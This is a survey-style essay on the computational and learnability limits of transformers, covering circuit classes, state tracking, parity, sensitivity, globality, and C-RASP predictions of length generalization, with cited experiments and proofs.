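If TC0 ≠ NC1, any transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision gets some five-cup sequence wrong at infinitely many input lengths. If it failed at only finitely many lengths, a TC0 circuit family could store the right answers for those lengths and solve the whole problem, which would make TC0 equal to NC1.

This holds for each model separately, and different models can fail at different lengths. For any given length, some large enough transformer gets every sequence of that length right. The objection from finite input lengths starts from this fact. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs and that transformers may easily solve the same problems on short ones.

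The errors also cannot be confined to a few strange sequences. We can disguise a list of shuffles by adding a random shuffle after each instruction and undoing it before the next. Merging each instruction with the shuffles around it gives a new list that looks completely random. This list has the same effect as the original followed by the last random shuffle, which is easy to undo. A circuit that was right on 60 percent of random lists could therefore solve any list by taking a majority vote over many disguised copies, with only a constant increase in depth. So if even non-uniform TC0 does not contain the five-cup problem, no fixed transformer can stay at 60 percent accuracy on random lists as they get longer. This matters for experiments because they usually test models on random sequences.

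If TC0 and NC1 are equal, the argument fails, but transformers could still be unable to follow five cups. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that transformers can probably recognize only some of the languages in TC0, and that this problem might not be among them.

### The conjecture in December 2026

TC0 ≠ NC1 was still unproved in early December 2026. *TC0 wires*, a page that tracks the problem, listed it as open in August, and no separation has been announced since. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-generated results compiled in October, does not include a proof of the separation among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science.

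The known lower bounds are surprisingly close to what a proof would need. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about

n^(1 + 1/cᵈ), with c ≈ 2.41

wires to compute parity. At depth three the exponent is about 1.07. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow from bounds of this form for an NC1-complete problem if they held for every c above 1, at all large enough depths. Nobody has managed to lower the constant. One obstacle is a result by Razborov and Rudich, which shows that many standard methods for proving circuit lower bounds would also break pseudorandom functions, a basic tool of cryptography. Naor and Reingold found functions in TC0 that appear to be pseudorandom, so a proof that TC0 is weak probably needs a different method.

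On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about algebraic circuits, which build polynomials by addition and multiplication. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that such a circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs a size of at least about e raised to (log n)^(4/3), which is more than any polynomial. Boolean circuits work on individual bits and may be much more powerful. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even its closest Boolean counterpart. That counterpart would not separate TC0 from NC1 either, because it concerns the permanent, a far harder problem than anything in NC1. Separating the two classes means showing that an easy problem needs more than constant depth. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave this open, since both classes lie inside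 P.

A day later, OpenAI posted a paper on matrix multiplication that also contained a new lower bound for Boolean circuits. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed the bound after publication, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). It concerns element distinctness, the problem of checking that no item in a list appears twice. For a list of n bits, a circuit of two-input gates needs at least about n(log n)^η gates, where η is a positive number that the proof does not specify. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear.

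This bound does not separate TC0 from NC1, because element distinctness is easy in constant depth. A circuit can compare every pair of items at once and check that each pair differs somewhere. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) includes a computer-checked construction of this kind whose size grows only as n². The bound is new because it applies to circuits of every depth. At any fixed depth, it is smaller than the 1997 bound for parity, since a power of log n grows more slowly than any power of n.

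In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that many other hardness results had relied on it. Its failure does not imply that TC0 = NC1, but it shows that a widely used hardness assumption can be false, which is a reason for caution about conditional theorems in general.

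### Limits that need no conjecture

Many of the fully proven limits on transformers concern function composition, in which the answer to one lookup is the input to the next. For example, a prompt might list each student's teacher and each teacher's room, then ask which room Ann's teacher uses. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably answer such questions once the lists have more entries than the layer has parameters.

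Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to several layers. Let H be the number of attention heads, d the vector dimension and p the number of bits per number. They proved that a decoder with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence when

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

for inputs of length n, as long as L is at most roughly log log n. A decoder is a transformer with the usual mask of language models, so it has to process an early table without access to anything later in the prompt, and later positions can draw only a limited amount of information from the result. The proof depends on this mask, which is how it avoids the barrier that Hahn noted for unconditional limits.

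This theorem does not apply to any real prompt. If H × d × p is 65,536, which is small for a modern language model, the bound for one layer applies only when n is at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. For two layers, n must be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The theorem also does not rule out that a deeper model could do the task. Composing a fixed number of functions is easy for constant-depth circuits, and a model with a few more layers can do one lookup after another. The unconditional results therefore show that particular combinations of depth and size fail. Showing that every fixed depth fails on the five-cup problem still requires assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1.

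### How much depth trained models need

If depth is the limit, a trained transformer should need more layers to follow cups through longer sequences, while a model that works step by step should not. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested this on A5 by comparing transformers with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which updates a stored vector after each symbol, and with three state-space models, which update theirs in a simpler way. For each sequence length, they recorded the fewest layers that reached 90 percent accuracy.

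A single-layer RNN learned the task at every sequence length the researchers tried. Transformers needed more layers as sequences grew, and so did two of the state-space models, S4 and Mamba. The researchers had proved that these two models, despite their sequential appearance, also compute only functions in TC0. This is good evidence for the parallelism tradeoff because it shows the predicted weakness in designs other than the transformer. The third state-space model, IDS4, uses an update rule that depends on the input, and one layer was enough. Its updates can still be merged in pairs, so it can run in about log n parallel rounds. The tradeoff is therefore milder than a choice between fully parallel and fully serial computation.

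A model can also fail to track shuffles for reasons other than the TC0 bound. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) proves that one layer of a common type of state-space model, at finite precision, cannot track any group in which order matters. That includes shuffles of three cups, which constant-depth circuits can track.

The pairwise method suggests that a transformer should need only about log n layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that this is enough for all regular languages, the tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading the input once. Their transformer repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up, and then applies nine more. The same weights work at every length. Much of the proof concerns how each position can tell when to take part in a merger,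 which requires division with remainder. If the layers may differ from each other and from one input length to another,

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough. By this formula, 32 layers can handle any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle strings of up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives the higher figures of 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.

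Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar result for finding routes in a network. The model first records which points have a direct link. To find a route from point i to point j, it looks in each round for a midpoint k where it has already found routes from i to k and from k to j. Each round doubles the length of the routes it can find, so about log₂ n rounds cover a network of n points. A model with 32 layers can handle 128 points this way, but the construction also uses n³ filler tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points, so the number of tokens would be a problem long before depth was.

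Other ways of adding computation are less effective. With a fixed number of layers, a transformer stays within TC0 even if the width of its vectors grows polynomially in n. It also stays there if it writes only about log n intermediate tokens before answering. Even logarithmic depth is probably not enough for tasks that are complete for polynomial time, such as checking if-then rules.

These theorems say which weights exist, so Merrill and Sabharwal also measured what training finds. They trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 elements. The models had to give the running product after each element. The researchers recorded the furthest position n at which a model was still at least 95 percent accurate, keeping the best of several runs for each size. With the width fixed at 512, they varied the number of layers d from 6 to 24 and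 found

d ≈ 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Doubling the sequence length thus took about five more layers, close to the four in the general construction. On this line, a 6-layer model stays accurate for about 23 positions and a 24-layer model for about 310. The construction would use 41 layers for 310 positions, so the trained models used somewhat fewer layers for this group.

Extra width helped much less. With six layers, the researchers varied the width w from 128 to 1,024 and found

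n ≈ 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

Increasing the width eightfold extended the accurate range from about 9 positions to about 30. If the trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to match the 24-layer model.

Both fits are close, although the one for width uses only four sizes. They are the best evidence that depth limits trained models on this task, because the depth needed grows about as slowly as the theory allows. The evidence from width is harder to interpret. The theory predicts that width must grow faster than any polynomial if TC0 ≠ NC1, and the fit suggests exponential growth. But wide, shallow solutions could exist that training fails to find, and these experiments do not rule this out. The experiments also tested models only at lengths that appeared in training, so they measure the sequence lengths a given depth can handle after training on them, not length generalization.

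## The view that training, not depth, sets the limit

Parity is in TC0, so depth can't explain why transformers fail at it. Suitable weights exist, but ordinary training does not find them. Training usually works by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on some examples. A transformer can't learn a problem this way if no sequence of such steps leads to weights that solve it. If that is the real obstacle, the problems transformers can learn lie well inside TC0.

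### A parity transformer built by hand

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down every weight of a two-layer transformer that computes parity. They put a marker in front of the string, so 10110 fills six positions, numbered 0 to 5. The computation then has three steps.

1. A head in the first layer averages over all the places and finds that 3/6 of them hold a one.
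2. The feed-forward network at each place i compares this share with i/6, which is part of the positional encoding. The two match only at place 3, so that place gets the value 1/6 and the others get 0.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd places and another favours even ones. The network subtracts the second result from the first. The answer is positive here because place 3 is odd, so the number of ones is odd too.

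For an even number of places n, the final value is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their places. If c is 1, the six-place example gives 0.042, which the output layer converts into a probability of 51.1 percent for "odd". With 1,000 places the probability is 50.00004 percent. In tests at lengths up to 1,000, the model was narrowly right on every string.

Layer normalization can widen this gap. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it greatly magnifies a vector whose entries are nearly equal. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. That caps the magnification, so the model's confidence again falls as strings get longer.

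Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same layers, heads and positional encodings as their own construction. These never learned parity, and neither did transformers with many other settings. To see why, they varied the single weight used to measure the share of ones in their construction, which should be 1. When the weight is 1.02 and the string has 50 ones, the network marks place 51 and wrongly answers "odd". At 1.04 it marks place 52 and correctly answers "even". The error therefore rises and falls so quickly as the weight changes that its slope is almost no help in finding the correct value.

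This first construction requires the input length in advance, because its positional encoding contains i/n. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes that requirement with a three-layer design. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) gave a four-layer construction that uses ordinary soft attention, works with or without a mask, and needs no layer normalization. They also proved that a single layer cannot compute parity. So weights that compute parity exist for a nearly standard transformer, and the difficulty of finding them in training needs another explanation.

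### Why sensitive functions have sharp minima

The oscillating weight might be a quirk of one design. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer for parity has a similar weakness once inputs are long enough. Their argument rests on average sensitivity. For a string x of n bits, let s(x, f) be the number of bits that would change the answer f(x) if flipped one at a time. The average over all strings is

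asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible. In a majority vote, a flip can change the result only when the vote is close. With three bits, six of the eight strings have a winning margin of one, and in each of those, flipping either of two bits changes the result. The average sensitivity is therefore 6 × 2/8, or 1.5. For long strings it is about √(2n/π), which is 8 for 101 bits and 80 for 10,001 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication and finding a median, which are also in TC0, as other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length.

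Since flipping one bit moves an average over n positions by only about 1/n, a transformer for parity has to turn that tiny difference into the opposite answer, either with large weights or with strong magnification in layer normalization. Hahn and Rofin write B for the magnification multiplied over all the layers and prove that

C × (average of B²) ≥ asₙ(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

where C depends on the size of the weights and H is the number of heads. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly as √(n/log n), so if the weights stay the same size, the magnification must grow without limit. For majority the right-hand side doesn't grow at all.

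Strong magnification is fragile because it requires the entries of some vector to be almost exactly equal just before normalization. In a wide model, almost any random change to the weights makes those entries less equal. The magnification then drops, the model becomes less sensitive to its input, and it no longer computes parity. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights together move a small distance in a random direction. If the correct outputs are 1 for even parity and −1 for odd, the sharpness of a wide model that computes parity approaches at least about 1 as strings get longer, however small the distance. A model that output 0 for every string would have a squared error of 1. The proof requires the width to be more than 12 times the number of layers, which is normal. LLaMA 7B, an open language model, has a width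 of 4,096 and 32 layers.

Correct weights for parity therefore sit at a very narrow minimum of the error, and the error a short distance away gives little indication that the minimum is there. This also affects length generalization, because weights that are slightly off may still work at the training lengths but will fail on long enough strings.

Hahn and Rofin tested this on two-layer transformers, training each on strings of a single length between 4 and 30. For parity, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and came close to the theoretical value of 1 at around 30 bits. For majority it rose by 0.0018 per bit, and for the task of reporting the first bit it hardly rose. At 25 bits, the error on parity stayed high for a long time, then suddenly fell to zero just as sharpness shot up.

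The researchers discarded runs that did not converge, so these figures describe the solutions training found, not how often it found them. The figures do show that training can fit parity when all strings have the same, fairly short length. At lengths in the hundreds, Hahn and Rofin could train comparable models for the other tasks but not for parity.

They also tested how transformers fill gaps in their data by drawing random yes-or-no functions of ten bits and training models on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the models behaved like less sensitive functions than the true ones. New models trained to copy those simpler functions had flatter minima than models trained on the originals. This supports the proposed link between sensitivity and the functions that training tends to produce, although the theorem describes only the shape of the error surface,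 not the path that training takes across it.

### When the argument proves too much

Average sensitivity alone doesn't determine whether a model will work on longer inputs. The task of reporting a string's first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, and transformers learn it readily. But when Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of length 10 and tested at length 1,000, accuracy was barely better than guessing, because the extra positions drew attention away from the first. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the input length, fixed the problem completely.

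Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replaced the average with the full range of sensitivities. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has, at every sufficiently large length N, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings on which no single flip changes the answer, where D is the width and L the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it with a fixed margin at large lengths take up zero volume. Majority has exponentially many, and the researchers conjecture that its weights take up a positive volume.

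The first-bit task has no such strings either, so the theorem rules it out along with parity, although the same researchers found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. Both can be true because the theorem holds only when N is sufficiently large. For a model with the width and depth of LLaMA 7B, the exponent is about 59, and there are fewer than N⁵⁹ strings in total until N passes about 535. The theorem can't take effect before then, and the real threshold may be much higher. Kövér and colleagues also proved that with the small constant that real software adds to layer normalization, every transformer with a fixed margin gives the same answer to all sufficiently long strings. That would also rule out majority, which transformers do learn. Results about very long inputs are therefore a poor guide to which tasks transformers can learn at ordinary lengths.

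*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an error bound for finite amounts of data by writing each function as a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. The bound's main sharpness term grows with the number of subsets and with the cube of their size. For the parity of all the bits, the bound grows exponentially with length in a single pass but only linearly with a chain of thought. However, it assumes that the learner finds flat solutions with small weights, and a large upper bound on the error doesn't show that the error itself is large. In one case with 20-bit strings, the fully proved bound becomes informative only after about 2 billion training examples, although there are only about a million different strings. Replacing one term with a measured value reduces the number of examples needed to 8,192.

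### Globality and the cycle task

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, start from the training data instead of the error surface. They ask how many input positions a learner must look at together before it gets any hint of the answer. The globality degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ

for some constant c. Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P̂ for the number of times each token occurs in the whole input, and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which is zero when the tokens and counts are no help in guessing Y. The counts come free because a head with equal scores can compute them.

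Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer starting from random weights can learn, with a polynomial amount of training, to do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as n grows. The improvement over guessing may be as small as 1/nᶜ. The conjecture puts the limit of what can be learned near NC0, far below TC0. NC0 is the class of constant-depth circuits with two-input gates, whose output can depend on only a fixed number of input bits.

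Their main example is a network of 2n points whose links form either one ring or two rings of n points each. The model gets the list of links and must decide whether two given points are connected. If there is one ring, the two points are on opposite sides of it. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A GPT-2-style model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task at n = 7 in 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. Training time rose roughly exponentially with n, including for models of 25 and 85 million parameters.

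The rings matter because a model can use a shortcut on random networks. On networks with 24 points and 24 one-way links, a model reached about 80 percent accuracy. Abbe and colleagues found that checking only whether the starting point has a link out and the destination has a link in gives about 82 percent. On test networks where this check didn't help, the trained model did no better than chance, even when the points were two links apart.

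Gradient descent provably fails on a version of the task with one ring or three. Many relabelled versions of this task share the same distribution of inputs, and their answers are almost uncorrelated. The average gradient is therefore nearly the same for all of them and gives the model almost no information about which one to learn.

Limited depth did not cause the failure at n = 7. Finding routes in general is probably outside TC0, but at this size the points are only seven links apart, and three rounds of doubling would cover that distance. A change to the training data gives stronger evidence. When Abbe and colleagues mixed in rings of every size from 2 to 7, the same architecture began to beat guessing on the same size-7 test within 30,000 steps. The result also shows that globality is a property of a particular set of examples rather than of the task itself, because adding easy cases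 lowers it.

### Teaching the steps

Chain of thought, which Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad, can also lower globality, but space to write is not enough by itself. They extended their impossibility proof to models that can write anything but are given no examples of what to write. The proof covers only training from random weights, so it doesn't apply to a pretrained language model that can already lay out a calculation.

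Training on examples of the steps makes a large difference. Writing out the running parity lowers the globality of parity to 2, and a transformer trained this way learned the parity of the first 200 bits in strings of 400. Parity already has a shallow circuit, so the benefit must come from easier learning, not extra depth. For the ring task, the model writes down each point in order around the ring, and it learns this quickly too.

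Such a model can still learn a procedure that works only for the number of steps it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained one on walks of 6 steps and tested it on walks of 12, with 24 points and 24 links in both cases. It was perfect on the short walks and failed on the long ones.

Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, hides every state except the latest and renumbers the positions, so that each step looks the same to the model however many came before. With this change, the model handled the 12-step walks. For parity, training on up to 30 bits produced models that worked on 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random seed. For addition, one input format extended the range from 10 digits to 18, and a less natural one extended it from 4 digits to 26. However, a person has to choose the states and the format. Accuracy still drops at some length, so the models had not learned a step that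 works at every length.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Sensitivity and globality agree on most simple tasks but not on parity itself.

| Task on n bits | Average sensitivity | Globality | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | about 0.8√n | constant | succeeds |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | succeeds, but can fail on much longer strings |
| Parity of n/2 chosen bits | n/2 | n/2 | fails as n grows |
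| Parity of all n bits | n | constant | can succeed at one short length, fails as n grows |

Full parity has constant globality because the number of ones determines the answer. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some standard transformer can learn it. Its first layer could average the bits, and later layers could memorize the right answer for each of the n + 1 possible averages. This may well be how models succeed at short fixed lengths. But neighbouring averages are only 1/n apart and always have opposite answers, so memorizing them gets harder as n grows. The transformers in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* could not even fit their training data on parity, so the evidence on this task favours sensitivity over globality as the explanation.

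Sensitivity does not easily explain results on the five-cup problem. Changing any one shuffle changes where the cups end up, so the problem is as sensitive to its input as parity. Yet Merrill and Sabharwal's deepest models learned to follow the cups for hundreds of positions. Hahn and Rofin's theorem does not strictly apply, because it covers unmasked models that read bits and give a single answer. Work on other kinds of input has mostly found correlations. For example, according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity goes with flatter minima for non-Boolean functions.

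The training signal may explain the success with cups. Those models had to give the arrangement after every shuffle, so each long sequence also contained short, easy cases, much like the mixture of ring sizes. When trained this way, models with more layers handled longer sequences, as the depth view predicts. The content of the training examples therefore seems to determine which limit a transformer meets first.

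## Counting programs as a predictor of length generalization

Sensitivity and globality help explain why training fails on some tasks, but they are less useful for explaining why some transformers trained only on short strings stay accurate on much longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives counting as a simple example. The model gets two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. Similar models trained on addition or parity did no better than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training.

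A fixed set of weights defines an output for strings of every length. If training finds weights that carry out a correct procedure, the same weights will work on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues therefore guessed that length generalization depends on how simple the procedure is for a transformer, and they used a programming language to measure that simplicity.

### Short programs without index arithmetic

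The language is a restricted form of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 so that its programs could be translated into transformer weights. RASP has no loops, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Each line of a program either changes the value at each position separately or acts like an attention head, selecting some positions and averaging their values.

RASP allows some operations that training rarely finds, so Zhou and colleagues removed them and called the result RASP-L, for "learnable". Numbers must be small integers. A program can check which of two positions comes first, or move to a neighbouring position, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as halving the input's length to find its middle. Positional encodings that support halving on inputs of 20 tokens may not support it on inputs of 50.

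The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably length-generalize if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also rule out any shorter program that works only on the training distribution. This second condition was not met when every counting sequence in training had the same length, and the model did not generalize at all.

Models also generalized to longer inputs on three other tasks with short programs: sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a string with no repeated tokens. To copy such a string, the model can find the current token in the prompt and write the token that follows it, a two-step lookup known as an induction head. Models trained on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings used only two different tokens, the lookup found many matches, and models failed on longer strings.

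Addition gave the researchers a chance to change the outcome instead of explaining it afterwards. They added index hints, which are letters that label the columns, so that 54 + 37 = 91 becomes

a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1

The model can now find the digits it needs by matching letters instead of calculating their positions. Writing the answer backwards, as b1a9, makes the program even shorter, because the model can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. With randomly chosen numbers, models generalized in both formats. The harder test used sums such as 381 + 619, where the carry runs through every column. Most models that wrote the answer backwards solved 50-digit sums of this type once their training included more than 40 digits, while models that wrote it forwards failed. Forward addition has a longer RASP-L program, and models using that format also generalized when the researchers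 trained them on carries of every length.

These results fit the conjecture well, but Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they could not find a short RASP-L program for it. They had not defined RASP-L precisely enough to prove that no such program exists.

### The language C-RASP

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced a simpler language, C-RASP, in 2024. Each line of a C-RASP program computes one value at every position i, using the input and earlier lines. The value is either a Boolean (true or false) or a count (a whole number).

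| Result | What a line can compute at position i |
|---|---|
| Boolean | whether the symbol at i is a particular letter |
| Boolean | NOT P(i), or P(i) AND Q(i) |
| Boolean | C(i) ≤ D(i), a comparison of two counts |
| Count | #[j ≤ i] P(j), the number of positions up to i where P is true |
| Count | C(i) + D(i), or C(i) − D(i) |
| Count | C(i) if P(i) is true, and D(i) otherwise |

The constants "true" and 1 are also available. The program accepts a string if its last Boolean is true at the last position. Only the prefix count, #[j ≤ i], moves information from one position to another.

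Majority takes three lines. This is what they compute on the string 10010, with ties counting as "yes":

| Line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones = #[symbol is 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| zeros = #[symbol is 0] | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| answer = (zeros ≤ ones) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The last entry is "no", so the program rejects the string.

Balanced brackets of one type take seven lines. The string)( has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in the wrong order:

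| Line | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens = #[symbol is an opening bracket] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes = #[symbol is a closing bracket] | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation = (opens < closes) | no | no | yes | no |
| violations = #[violation] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| matched = (violations = 0) | yes | yes | no | no |
| equal = (opens = closes) | no | yes | no | yes |
| answer = matched AND equal | no | yes | no | no |

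The fourth line counts the results of an earlier comparison, so it still records the mistake at position 3 even though the totals are equal again at position 4. On the string (), there are no violations and the totals match at the end, so the program accepts.

These programs are easy to translate into transformers, because an attention head with equal scores can compute a prefix count divided by the number of positions so far. All counts at a given position are divided by the same number, so comparing the results is equivalent to comparing the counts.

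### Why parity and two types of bracket have no program

Parity has no C-RASP program, even for strings made up entirely of ones. On such a string, a count of the ones increases by one at every position, so comparing sums of counts means comparing two linear functions of position. Their graphs cross at most once unless they coincide, so the result of the comparison eventually stops changing. After that, a later step that counts those results adds either one at every position or nothing, so its count is also linear. The program's answer therefore eventually stops changing, however many steps it has, while parity changes with every symbol.

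Tracking five cups through a list of swaps includes parity as a special case, because if the list repeats a single swap, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. C-RASP cannot express parity, so it cannot express the five-cup problem either, whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended C-RASP with periodic tests, such as whether i is even, and local tests, such as whether j is immediately before i. A periodic test is enough to tell whether a string of ones has even length, but it does not help with parity once zeros can appear between the ones. For example, a program might have only a periodic test for even positions and local tests that reach back at most three places. If each 1 is replaced with the block 00001000, every 1 is in an even position,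 numbering from zero, and all its near neighbours are zeros. The tests then give the same results for each 1, so the program has only plain counting left, which cannot determine parity. A long enough block makes any other set of periodic and local tests useless in the same way.

C-RASP programs cannot check whether brackets of two types match, because counts hold too little information. Suppose the first half of a string consists of 1,000 opening brackets, each round or square. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such halves, or about 10³⁰¹, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. Without positional tests, a C-RASP program carries only the current value of each prefix count into the second half. Ten counts between 0 and 1,000 can take only about 10³⁰ combinations of values, so the program cannot tell many of the first halves apart. More counts would help at this length, but any fixed number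 of counts is too few for long enough strings, because the number of combinations grows polynomially with length and the number of bracket sequences grows exponentially. Local tests add information about only a fixed number of recent symbols.

Huang and colleagues also used this argument to rule out copying arbitrary strings. Addition is at least as hard, since adding zero means copying the other number. C-RASP therefore accounts for transformers' failure on addition, which circuit depth could not explain because addition is in AC0.

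C-RASP also has no program, even with positional tests, for the less obvious task of deciding whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. A machine that remembers one bit can do this, and so can an AC0 circuit. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) gives the lack of a C-RASP program as the reason for the persistent errors that Liu and colleagues found on FlipFlop, a memory task in which the model must report the last value written.

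### What the idealized learner guarantees

A program shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as happened with the hand-built transformer for parity. Huang and colleagues connected programs to learning with a theorem about an idealized learner. For each context length n, the learner picks, from all transformers that are correct on every input of length up to n/2, one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. If the task has a program in the right version of C-RASP, then for every n above some N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of length up to n.

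In the proof, a program gives a correct transformer at every input length, and the complexity of these transformers stays below some bound. The learner prefers simple transformers, so the ones it chooses stay below a similar bound, and only finitely many different procedures exist below that bound. Each wrong procedure makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include all those mistakes, only correct procedures remain. The argument works for any training length that grows without limit, so the factor of two isn't essential.

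Plain C-RASP corresponds to transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE), and C-RASP with periodic and local tests corresponds to those with learned absolute encodings, which give each position its own trained vector. The proof for absolute encodings needs a new object called a limit transformer, because a model with a longer context has more of these vectors and so more parameters. A limit transformer has an unlimited context but can use position only in periodic and local ways, so a finite description covers every length.

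This setup differs considerably from ordinary training. The learner sees every input up to half the context length. If that half is 50 symbols, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ binary strings, whereas a standard run in Huang and colleagues' experiments used at most 1.9 million. The learner also finds a nearly optimal transformer by definition, but gradient descent can get stuck, as it does on parity.

The complexity score adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and similar quantities, but not the width. It also penalizes attention that depends only on position and links distant places. Without this penalty, a model trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens could have a strong link between positions 1 and 80 that has no effect on any training example. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but the researchers argue that random starting weights have a similar effect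 because they tend to make these links weak in wide models.

Their transformers also differ slightly from standard ones. They round the attention scores to a fixed precision, then multiply them by the logarithm of the input length, as in Chiang and Cholak's remedy for the first-bit task. The theory leaves out layer normalization, although the researchers describe how to include it. The theory also requires the model to use the same procedure wherever the input sits in the context, and the researchers encouraged this by starting each training example at a random position.

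The theorem gives no value for N₀, and according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no algorithm can compute such bounds for C-RASP in general. The theorem's guarantee of failure is also weaker than its guarantee of success. If no limit transformer can do a task, the learner must fail infinitely often for some choice of training lengths, but it might still generalize from n/2 to n. A task without a C-RASP program could also have a limit transformer, since nobody knows whether C-RASP and limit transformers are equally powerful.

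### How well the programs predict training

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Their algorithmic tasks included two versions of majority, which appear in one row here.

| Task | Program without positions | Program with positions | In AC0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 2 or 26 symbols | yes | yes | no |
| Sorting distinct numbers | yes | yes | yes |
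| Three interleaved majorities | none found | yes | no |
| Copying without repeats | no | yes | yes |
| Copying with repeats | no | no | yes |
| Binary addition | no | no | yes |
| Parity | no | no | no |

Models with absolute encodings generalized on tasks that have a program with positions, and NoPE models generalized on tasks that have a program without positions. Membership in AC0 was not a useful predictor, since models generalized on majority, which is outside AC0, but not on addition, which is in it.

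The second set of tasks was 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues assembled in 2020. The researchers found programs with positional tests for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. Models generalized only on the 13. One of these was a language of brackets nested up to 12 deep. Dot-depth, a standard measure of complexity for regular languages, ranks it as much harder than the last-letter task, on which models failed.

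For each task, the researchers tried many model sizes and learning rates. Among the settings that were perfect on the training lengths, they kept the one that worked best on lengths of 51 to 100. This makes the failures more convincing, because even the best setting failed. The successes show what a well-chosen model can do, and an arbitrary model might do worse. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) extends the test to training lengths of up to 200 and test lengths of up to 500. Across random seeds, accuracy stayed high on regular languages with C-RASP programs and fell steadily with length on those without.

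### Layers, products and sample sizes

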